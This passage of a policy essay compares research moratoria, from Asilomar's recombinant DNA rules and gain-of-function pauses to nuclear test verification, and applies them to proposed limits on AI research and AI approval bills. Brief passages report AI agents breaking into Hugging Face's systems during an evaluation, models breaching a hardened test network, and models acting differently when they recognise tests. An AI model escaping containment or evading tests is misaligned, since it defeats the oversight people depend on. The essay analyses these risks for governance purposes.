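Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the phrase. Nobody inspected any laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no violation came to light. The claim is quite believable for university scientists. Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method, both signed, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop experiments he had already begun. The halt lasted seven months and did not restrict most of the field. Scientists also get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing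 would have exposed a violation.

None of this would have restrained a secret weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union had already begun a hidden programme to use the new genetics for biological weapons, and it is not publicly known whether its scientists postponed any work during those seven months.

### From a halt to containment

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with almost no new data. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict categories of restriction, while the virologist Andrew Lewis wanted some work to wait for safer materials. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement.

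*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment for scientists to match to the estimated risk. At the lowest, people wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Scientists were still to defer some experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes. The organisers expected the risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first".

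Containment could replace the halt, even though nobody had measured how much harm a modified organism would do, because it reduced the chance that one would escape and survive. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by the harm the organism would then do. Using a bacterium that is 1,000 times less likely to survive outside the laboratory therefore makes the expected harm 1,000 times smaller, however large the harm would be, and scientists could measure survival. At Asilomar the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the idea of deliberately weakened bacteria, and one group of participants worked on designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

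The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement the next day as interim rules. In June 1976 it replaced them with stricter guidelines for its own laboratories and everyone it funded (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Each permitted experiment needed a combination of the two.

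| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with it | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| The most dangerous microbes, and genes for powerful toxins | Not permitted |

A weakened strain qualified as EK2 only if the foreign DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions in no more than about one cell in 100 million. An accident that released 1,000 such bacteria would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving a survivor with that DNA. A ten-litre culture can hold around 10¹³ bacteria, so releasing all of it could leave about 100,000 survivors. This helps to explain why the guidelines also limited cultures of recombinants known to make harmful products to ten litres.

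The guidelines now permitted experiments like the one Berg had postponed, but until somebody produced an EK3 strain, only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do them. The ranking of experiments still depended on guesses about *H*, which Singer calls "conjectural and speculative". *Current Opinion* (1976), by the activist scientists' group Science for the People, objected that the ranking relied on a subjective division between "higher" and "lower" organisms, with no experimental measure of risk. If the division was wrong, people might be in more danger from the supposedly safer experiments, because those had the weakest barriers. The guidelines offered no real answer to this beyond caution and a promise to review the rules every year.

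### A city makes it law

Harvard University planned a recombinant DNA laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the council later extended the moratorium by three months. Meanwhile, a board of nine residents, none of them research scientists, studied the problem.

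The board recommended letting the research continue under conditions. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that the mayor tried to ban it completely but failed. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), every laboratory in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for its work. The city prohibited any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, and if NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

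The councillors could write an enforceable law because scientists had already turned a vague danger into levels that an inspector could check. The law did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom.

NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, after a 1977 conference led scientists to dismiss the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them. Scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore probably halted research that was safe, though the delay did little harm. In 1974, it was hard to see how anyone could find out that the research was safe without doing some of the experiments.

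### What the organisers left out

Keeping the subject narrow helped the organisers agree on a list quickly. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that David Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two topics, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who controls research, but did not. Berg and Singer defend the choice as deliberate, saying that there was too little time and that such uses were too speculative to discuss in 1975.

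That defence is fair for human engineering, which was decades away, but weaker for weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have helped the participants understand that threat. The Asilomar rules were designed to prevent accidents, and a voluntary list would hardly have deterred someone who wanted a dangerous microbe.

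Commercial interests were also missing from the agenda. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew, and worried that publicity about it would disrupt the discussion of safety. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that in the race that followed to clone the gene for insulin, a team at Boyer's university broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar, so even if compliance had been universal before, it was not once a valuable product was at stake.

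### A mirror-image bacterium

Nobody has built a mirror-image bacterium, but biologists can say exactly what one would be, which nobody could do for the dangerous organism feared in 1974. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its DNA almost entirely from right-handed parts and its proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists which structures would be reversed and proposes a way to detect them.

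In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. *Mirror life at the crossroads* summarises their warning that somebody might be able to create the bacteria within 10 to 30 years, that they would have no natural predators, and that immune systems might not work against them. The scientists argued that nobody should make mirror life unless new data dispelled these concerns. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would not interact with other life.

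The danger is still conjectural, since it would be reckless to release mirror bacteria to test it. But researchers can study parts of the problem without making any. For example, the simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that some existing drugs would work less well against them.

The harder question is which earlier steps to stop. According to *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, scientists are already making mirror proteins and nucleic acids and working on mirror enzymes. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, in China, used a mirror enzyme to make the RNA parts of a mirror ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins. A working mirror ribosome could mass-produce mirror proteins for drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but a mirror bacterium would also need one. *Computational Perspectives on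 Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* argues that scientists should take no further steps until they have effective ways to contain the result.

Some of the steps needed to build a mirror cell do not involve mirror molecules. Nobody yet knows how to assemble a living cell from non-living parts, and whoever learns to do it with ordinary molecules will have solved much of the problem for mirror ones. A ban on building a mirror cell would be clear and would restrict very little other research, but it might take effect only at the last step. Stopping earlier would leave a larger safety margin but would also block research on drugs or on ordinary artificial cells. In 2026 scientists agreed on what they wanted to prevent but were still arguing about where to stop.

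### A list for AI

Nobody can describe superintelligence as exactly as a mirror bacterium, so a list of forbidden experiments could include only the steps leading up to it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but would extend them to entirely different approaches to AI if these looked likely to lead to superintelligence, because such approaches might need too little computing power for a compute cap to affect them.

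In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names some candidates for prohibition, such as research on general-purpose capabilities, better AI chips, and methods for training a model across scattered groups of chips. These are aims more than a list. He leaves the boundary open and treats the choice of research to prohibit as outside his subject. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but an inspector could not start without knowing which research is prohibited.

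Chip limits would not be enough to replace the research ban. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 of these chips outside monitored facilities, so someone could use them to discover a better training method while breaking only the research ban.

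| Possible entry on the list | Could an inspector recognise it? | Useful work it might also stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model across scattered chips | Usually, because the goal is distinctive | Letting hospitals train a shared model without pooling patients' records |
| Designing faster AI chips | Usually, because few companies can make them | Chips with the built-in monitoring that the agreement needs |
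| New training methods for general-purpose models | Often, with access to the code | New ways to make models honest |
| Using AI to do AI research | Only in extreme cases | Automated safety research and ordinary programming |
| Any work that leads to superintelligence | No | Almost anything |

The first two entries are the most like the 1974 list because they describe an operation, while the last describes a feared outcome. If Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to defer "any experiment that could cause an epidemic", every laboratory would have decided for itself, and most would probably have carried on.

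For medium-sized training runs, the draft lists approved methods instead of forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Like the Berg letter's exemption for combinations that already existed in nature, the list permits what people have already seen, and it stops what is new. An inspector would not need to predict whether a new method was dangerous. But developers would also have to wait for approval to use a new method that made training safer rather than more powerful.

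### Research that serves both purposes

Safety research and capabilities research often use the same techniques. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic who wanted to understand how language models work described "induction heads", parts of a model that help it to continue patterns from earlier in a text. By the end of that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues had used a test based on induction heads while designing H3, an architecture meant to handle long texts with less computation. A referee who read only a proposal for the Anthropic research would have had little reason to stop it.

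Research meant to improve capabilities can also help safety. Researchers first asked models to write out their reasoning step by step because it raised scores, and companies now read that reasoning to catch models that are planning to misbehave. Testing can improve capabilities too, because an evaluator who builds better tools to find out whether a model can hack has also built a better hacking system. A strict ban on improving capabilities could therefore make this kind of testing illegal.

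Sorting projects by purpose is unreliable because researchers can describe the same work in different ways, which was also a weakness of Metzinger's ban on research that "directly aims at" consciousness. Sorting them by results would mean waiting until the work was done. The 1974 list avoided both problems because a biologist could identify the risky ingredient in advance. A few AI techniques can also be identified in advance, and those seem worth listing, but banning them would not halt progress towards superintelligence.

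AI developers also could not simply replace the halt with containment, as biologists did next. A weakened bacterium does not get better at escaping when it becomes more harmful, so biologists could reduce *q* without knowing *H*. A more capable AI system is likely to be both more dangerous and better at escaping, and it might behave differently when it recognises a test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were supposed to be taking part in an evaluation. Containment is still worth having, but developers can infer much less about the next model from a low escape rate measured on the current one.

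The draft agreement has a "controlled" category, between permitted and banned, for research that could proceed under monitoring. Most work that serves both safety and capability would presumably belong there. Biologists reviewing an experiment in 1976 could look up its containment level in a table, but someone reviewing a project on, say, how language models store facts would have to predict whether the results would help safety or capability more. Researchers who know the subject well would often disagree.

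## Deciding unclear cases: the pauses on gain-of-function research

Virologists and the officials who fund them have argued over predictions of this kind since 2012. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists do it to find out which natural strains might start a pandemic, and to test vaccines and drugs. But nobody knows for sure if an altered virus has gained the ability until someone makes it, and by then the danger exists. Scientists and American officials have tried seven sets of rules for judging such work in advance.

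### The bird flu halt

In late 2011, the public learned that teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012, during an argument over whether journals should print the results in full, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause.

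The researchers agreed to stop work that would produce H5N1 viruses "more transmissible in mammals", and to stop experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. Anyone could recognise experiments with the existing viruses, because those were stored in known freezers. Identifying the other work required predicting what it would produce, and the researchers appointed nobody to rule on that, so each decided alone. This probably mattered little, since the leaders of both teams had signed. Nobody published a count of the experiments that stopped.

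The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for countries that had settled their safety conditions, and a month later the US health department published its own conditions for funding. These required, among other things, that the virus could plausibly evolve in nature and that no safer method could answer the same question. The conditions applied only to H5N1. By August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others had announced plans for similar work on H7N9, a different bird flu, and the department had to extend its rules.

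### "Reasonably anticipated"

In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October the White House paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Scientists could go on testing natural strains unless they expected the tests to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

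The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later let 10 of them go ahead, five on flu and five on MERS, the New York Times reported in December 2017.

The MERS projects show why so many projects needed exemptions. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs on them. The pause's wording covered this work because an adapted virus would be more harmful in a mammal. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, objected that adapting the virus to mice would not make it more dangerous to people. The wording used mammals as a proxy for people because nobody could test such a virus on people, but the proxy was poor in this case.

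NIH had a harder case in 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, planned to make hybrids of bat coronaviruses. NIH staff thought the pause might cover this. EcoHealth replied that nobody had shown that the original virus infects people, and that similar hybrids had turned out weaker. NIH accepted the argument, but required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH if any hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the original virus.

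This was sensible because it replaced a doubtful prediction with a measurement. But EcoHealth and its partners held the measurements. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that this was "an unexpected result of the research" and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.) If the result was unexpected, the project was never "reasonably anticipated" to produce it, so NIH could have applied the rule perfectly and still let the project through.

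### A committee with little to do

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review the riskiest proposals. The new rules covered any pathogen, but only if researchers reasonably anticipated creating, transferring or using an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*. This was a pathogen that somebody had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A referee had to make an uncertain judgement about each condition, and a project avoided review if the referee decided that even one condition was not met.

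The committee saw only the proposals that the funding agency sent it. By January 2023 it had received three, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The narrower definition must explain part of the drop from 21 to three. But the auditors also found that the department had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", and recommended that it do so. The committee kept its deliberations confidential, so researchers could not learn from its rulings what the policy covered.

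In 2022 scientists at Boston University made a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the milder Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while the original virus killed all of the mice given it and Omicron killed none. The university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original, and critics said it was far more dangerous than Omicron. The mouse results supported both claims. The two sides disagreed about which virus to compare the hybrid with, and further testing could not have settled that.

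### Three policies in two years

The White House finally defined "reasonably anticipated" in May 2024. A result met the standard if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Researchers were to assess their own work, their institution would check the assessment, and the most worrying projects would go to the funding department. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, so nobody found out how well the definition worked.

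Trump's order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covered work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. It therefore covered outcomes that researchers intended or had already produced, but not those they merely should have foreseen. Agencies had 120 days to produce a full policy, but it took 441. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work.

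Meanwhile officials had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies. All 40 projects remained suspended when the new policy came out in July 2026, and they will stay suspended until agencies have issued detailed guidance, due in mid-November, and set up a review board.

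*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts projects by how likely they are to produce one of the seven outcomes. If a project "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes, and could seriously harm society, it cannot have federal money. If it only has the *potential* to do so, it must wait for the board. Everything else can go ahead. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood", in almost the same words as the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated". It does not define "substantial risk" or give a number for either phrase.

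The researcher makes the first ruling in writing, and the institution certifies it. The board can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. A researcher who fails to *recognise* that a project has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years. One who declares too much risks no penalty, only a delay while the board reviews the project, which is supposed to take about 90 days. Anyone with a doubtful project therefore has good reason to declare it or drop it. The drafters may have wanted this, but it also makes the number of declared projects a poor measure of how much dangerous research there is.

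On its web page for the policy, ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness agency, describes it as a "single, clear standard" in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, told reporters that it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch's complaint is more telling because he wants dangerous research to stop, and after 14 years he still cannot tell from the text which research that is.

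### What to do with a doubtful project

A referee can study each doubtful project and rule on it, as the 2017 committee did and the new board will. Case-by-case rulings use the most information, but they are slow and depend on somebody submitting the cases. They clarify the rule over time only if people can read them. The new board must report publicly on its recommendations every year, which is an improvement on its predecessor.

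With a waiver, by contrast, the referee accepts that the rule covers a project but lets it proceed for a stated reason, such as an emergency. Drafters can then keep a broad definition without stopping all the research that meets it. But when 10 of 21 projects end up exempt, either the definition is much too broad or the people granting exemptions are too generous, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. In 2026 the government kept a faster track for emergencies and national security, with a ruling within 30 days, but no general waiver for research that meets the definition.

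If a case is still doubtful after all this, or the referee runs out of time, a default determines whether the project stops or goes ahead. The burden of proof determines which side has to produce the evidence and loses if there is too little of it. Putting that burden on the developer can amount to a ban. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without an outcome to show that its chance is below 1%. No virologist can point to 300 comparable experiments, and the trials themselves might be what the moratorium is meant to prevent.

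The best default depends on what each mistake costs. Call the cost of wrongly stopping a project *c*₁ and the cost of wrongly allowing one *c*₂ (the *B* and *H* of the first section). If *p* is the probability that the project has the prohibited property, allowing it costs *p* × *c*₂ on average and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, so stopping is better when

*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If *c*₂ is 99 times *c*₁, the line is 1%.

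A review is a third choice, with its own cost. Suppose that *c*₁ is 100, *c*₂ is 9,900, a review costs 10, and reviewers are wrong a fifth of the time in each direction. The average cost of choosing a review is then 10 plus a fifth of the weighted average of *c*₁ and *c*₂, where each weight is the probability that the case is one in which that mistake is possible.

| Probability of the property | Average cost of allowing | Average cost of stopping | Average cost of review |
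|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 226 |

The choice with the smallest expected loss is to allow the project in the top row, review it in the middle one and stop it in the bottom one. The 2026 policy follows the same pattern, so its structure is reasonable. But with these reviewers, a review is worth having only when *p* is between about 0.4% and 3.4%. That range would widen to 0.1% to 90% if they never made mistakes, and a review would never be worth having if they did no better than a coin toss. Reviewers make more mistakes when the property is harder to measure, so more cases have to be settled by the default.

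The policy's wording may also put the line in the wrong place. It exempts outcomes that experts consider "highly unlikely". On the standard scale that American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5% to 20%. A biologist who read "highly unlikely" the same way could in good faith approve an experiment with a 5% chance of creating something terrible, although anyone who thinks *c*₂ is 99 times *c*₁ should set the limit at 1%. Stating a numerical limit would not improve the forecasts, but it would at least make clear that two referees who disagreed were disagreeing about the biology and not about what the phrase meant.

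### Why nobody agrees about the costs

In gain-of-function research, *c*₂ is the harm a pandemic would do multiplied by the chance that the virus gets out and spreads. Scientists have disagreed widely about this chance. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity researcher, used American records of laboratory infections to estimate it for work on highly transmissible, virulent flu. They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did such work, which meant an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied in 2015 with figures for his own laboratory, which had many extra precautions, and calculated that an infection would escape about once in 33 billion years.

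The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. At Fouchier's rate, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would average about 0.04 deaths per year of work. Almost any scientific benefit would justify that risk, but very few would justify the risk at the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Fouchier reasonably argued that a laboratory with better precautions than average should have fewer accidents. But his figure of 33 billion years holds only if every precaution works as designed, and government laboratories mislaid smallpox despite their precautions. NIH commissioned an assessment of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon found too little data on human error to estimate the likelihood of an accident, and mostly compared the risks of different experiments.

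People disagree about *c*₁ as well. When the 2026 policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down several of the categories of research it covers would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. Critics of the experiments have long replied to arguments like Segal's that safer methods could produce most of the same knowledge. If so, *c*₁ is only the extra benefit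 of using the dangerous methods, which may be small, though it could be large for the suspended tuberculosis projects.

Honest people can also draw the line in different places because they stand to lose different things. A researcher whose project stops loses a grant and perhaps a career, while the risk of a pandemic is spread over everyone on Earth. Officials have reason to lean towards stopping research, because everybody would know who had approved an experiment that started a pandemic, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a drug that arrived two years late.

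### Approval before release

Congress is considering similar rules for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the default would be to stop. Independent organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

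The sponsors put the burden of proof on the developer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate for similar measures in a September letter published by ARI (2026), including mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

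Under the pathogen policies, a biologist needs a ruling before making the virus, whereas with this kind of approval an AI developer would train the model and then submit it. The referee would have far better evidence, because it could test the finished model instead of predicting what it will be like. But the ruling would come too late if training is itself dangerous or if somebody steals the model in the meantime. This gap is wider in MONITOR than in SAFE, because under MONITOR a company could go on using an unapproved model for its own research. SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

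SAFE's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then the default would be "go", and officials would have to show that a model posed what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". In 2026, the best models took about eight months to go from occasionally breaking into AISI's weakly defended network to breaking into its hardened one every time.

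In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated. Under the bill, AI models would always have been allowed by default, and the government could have blocked one only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After similar complaints from other safety advocates, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

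The error-cost rule helps show what is wrong with the draft's wording. Suppose that blocking a harmless model for a few months costs $100 million. If the feared harm is $1 billion, officials should block the model when the chance of that harm is above about 9%. If the feared harm is $1 trillion, they should block it above 0.01%. No court is likely to call a 1 in 10,000 chance "imminent". The draft sets a minimum size for the harm but doesn't lower the required probability enough as the harm grows, so it would protect people best against the smaller disasters. The draft's supporters could reply, correctly, that a government allowed to act on a 0.01% chance could block almost anything.

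A review deadline can change the default from waiting to proceeding without anyone noticing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a governance framework that requires CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Under the pathogen policy, a project with a late review keeps waiting. Whoever sets the reviewer's budget can quietly change how strict either rule is, because delays loosen the first and tighten the second.

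### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues would ideally use a risk ceiling, under which a company could do anything that kept outside assessors' estimate of its risk below a limit. Nobody would have to decide whether a model has a prohibited property, and companies would have reasons to be careful that a list or a cap cannot give them. For example, Lifland and colleagues expect that companies would coordinate on AI algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, because each company's risk estimate would fall. Under a compute cap, using less efficient algorithms would only use up the allowance faster.

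They admit that the estimates would be subjective, and the flu dispute suggests how badly experts could disagree. Lipsitch and Fouchier were both experts arguing about a single, fairly well understood kind of accident. Experience would not settle an argument about existential risk either. By the rule of three, it would take 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe to show that the risk had been below 1% a month, and the first catastrophe would end the test.

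The way officials combined the estimates could matter more than the ceiling. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The company may continue if officials use the median, 0.5%, but must stop if they use the mean, about 2.6%. If the five are equally credible, the mean is the right figure for weighing expected harm, but it lets one very pessimistic assessor shut down a company. A company that could choose its own assessor would be unlikely to choose that one. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but companies could still shop around for a lenient evaluator.

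A regulator could assign assessors at random and track the accuracy of their smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular hacking test. An assessor who does well on these may still be badly wrong about extinction, but one who keeps getting them wrong should probably not decide whether a company can continue its work.

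## Enforcing limits near the edge of detection: nuclear tests

Governments often argue about nuclear tests after a tremor has already happened, while virologists and their funders mostly argue about experiments that nobody has done yet. Since 1958, governments have tried an informal halt to tests, a limit on the size of explosions and a complete ban, and each led to a dispute over what the instruments could show.

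### A halt without inspectors

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of monitoring posts for a future test ban. Underground tests were hard to identify because their seismic signals resemble those of earthquakes. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which travel like sound. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The difference is usually clear for a large event but can be hard to see in a small one, and small earthquakes are very common.

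The experts had to judge their network largely on data from a single underground nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower still offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. A week into the talks, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had continued testing. Soviet tests then stopped too. But American underground tests that October had shown that the Geneva network would detect less than the experts had thought.

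American scientists also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. The pressure on the walls would be too low to crush the rock, so much less of the energy would go into seismic waves. In December 1959, Vice President Nixon and other senior officials discussed decoupling at a secret meeting, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told them that the network should identify explosions above a few kilotons, but not reliably below that. (One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) If decoupling worked, a country could hide much larger tests. But a big enough hole would cost $20–50 million, and Kistiakowsky doubted that the Soviet Union would go to the trouble. He said that a country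 could also test a bomb behind the Moon, but questioned whether any would.

The officials could not agree on what counted as a test. The military wanted to do experiments that would release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, to make sure that bombs would not go off by accident. The secretary of state was willing to call them experiments, but the head of the Atomic Energy Commission expected newspapers to call them weapons tests. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly did about 35 of them during the moratorium. The United States was worried about Soviet tests too small to detect, but the Soviet Union could not detect these experiments either and might well have called them tests.

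Eisenhower let the American pledge expire at the end of 1959, declaring the country "free to resume" testing but promising to give notice first. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1960), he proposed banning only the tests that could be monitored, and in an accompanying statement the White House offered joint research to extend the ban to smaller ones. For underground tests, American negotiators suggested a limit of 4.75 on the scale of seismic magnitude. This was a clever choice because the limit applied directly to what the instruments measured, so nobody would have to work out the size of the bomb.

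The moratorium ended with tests that everyone could detect, rather than with a muffled explosion. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in the atmosphere, and two months later it set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. Better seismometers would not have saved the moratorium, since either country could leave whenever it liked. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to monitor.

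### Was it 150 kilotons or 250?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, starting in 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials had considered 75 and 100 kilotons, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismic stations worldwide could easily detect an explosion that large, so hardly anyone worried about missing one, and the dispute was about how to measure its size.

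Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m*:

*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y* + *b*.

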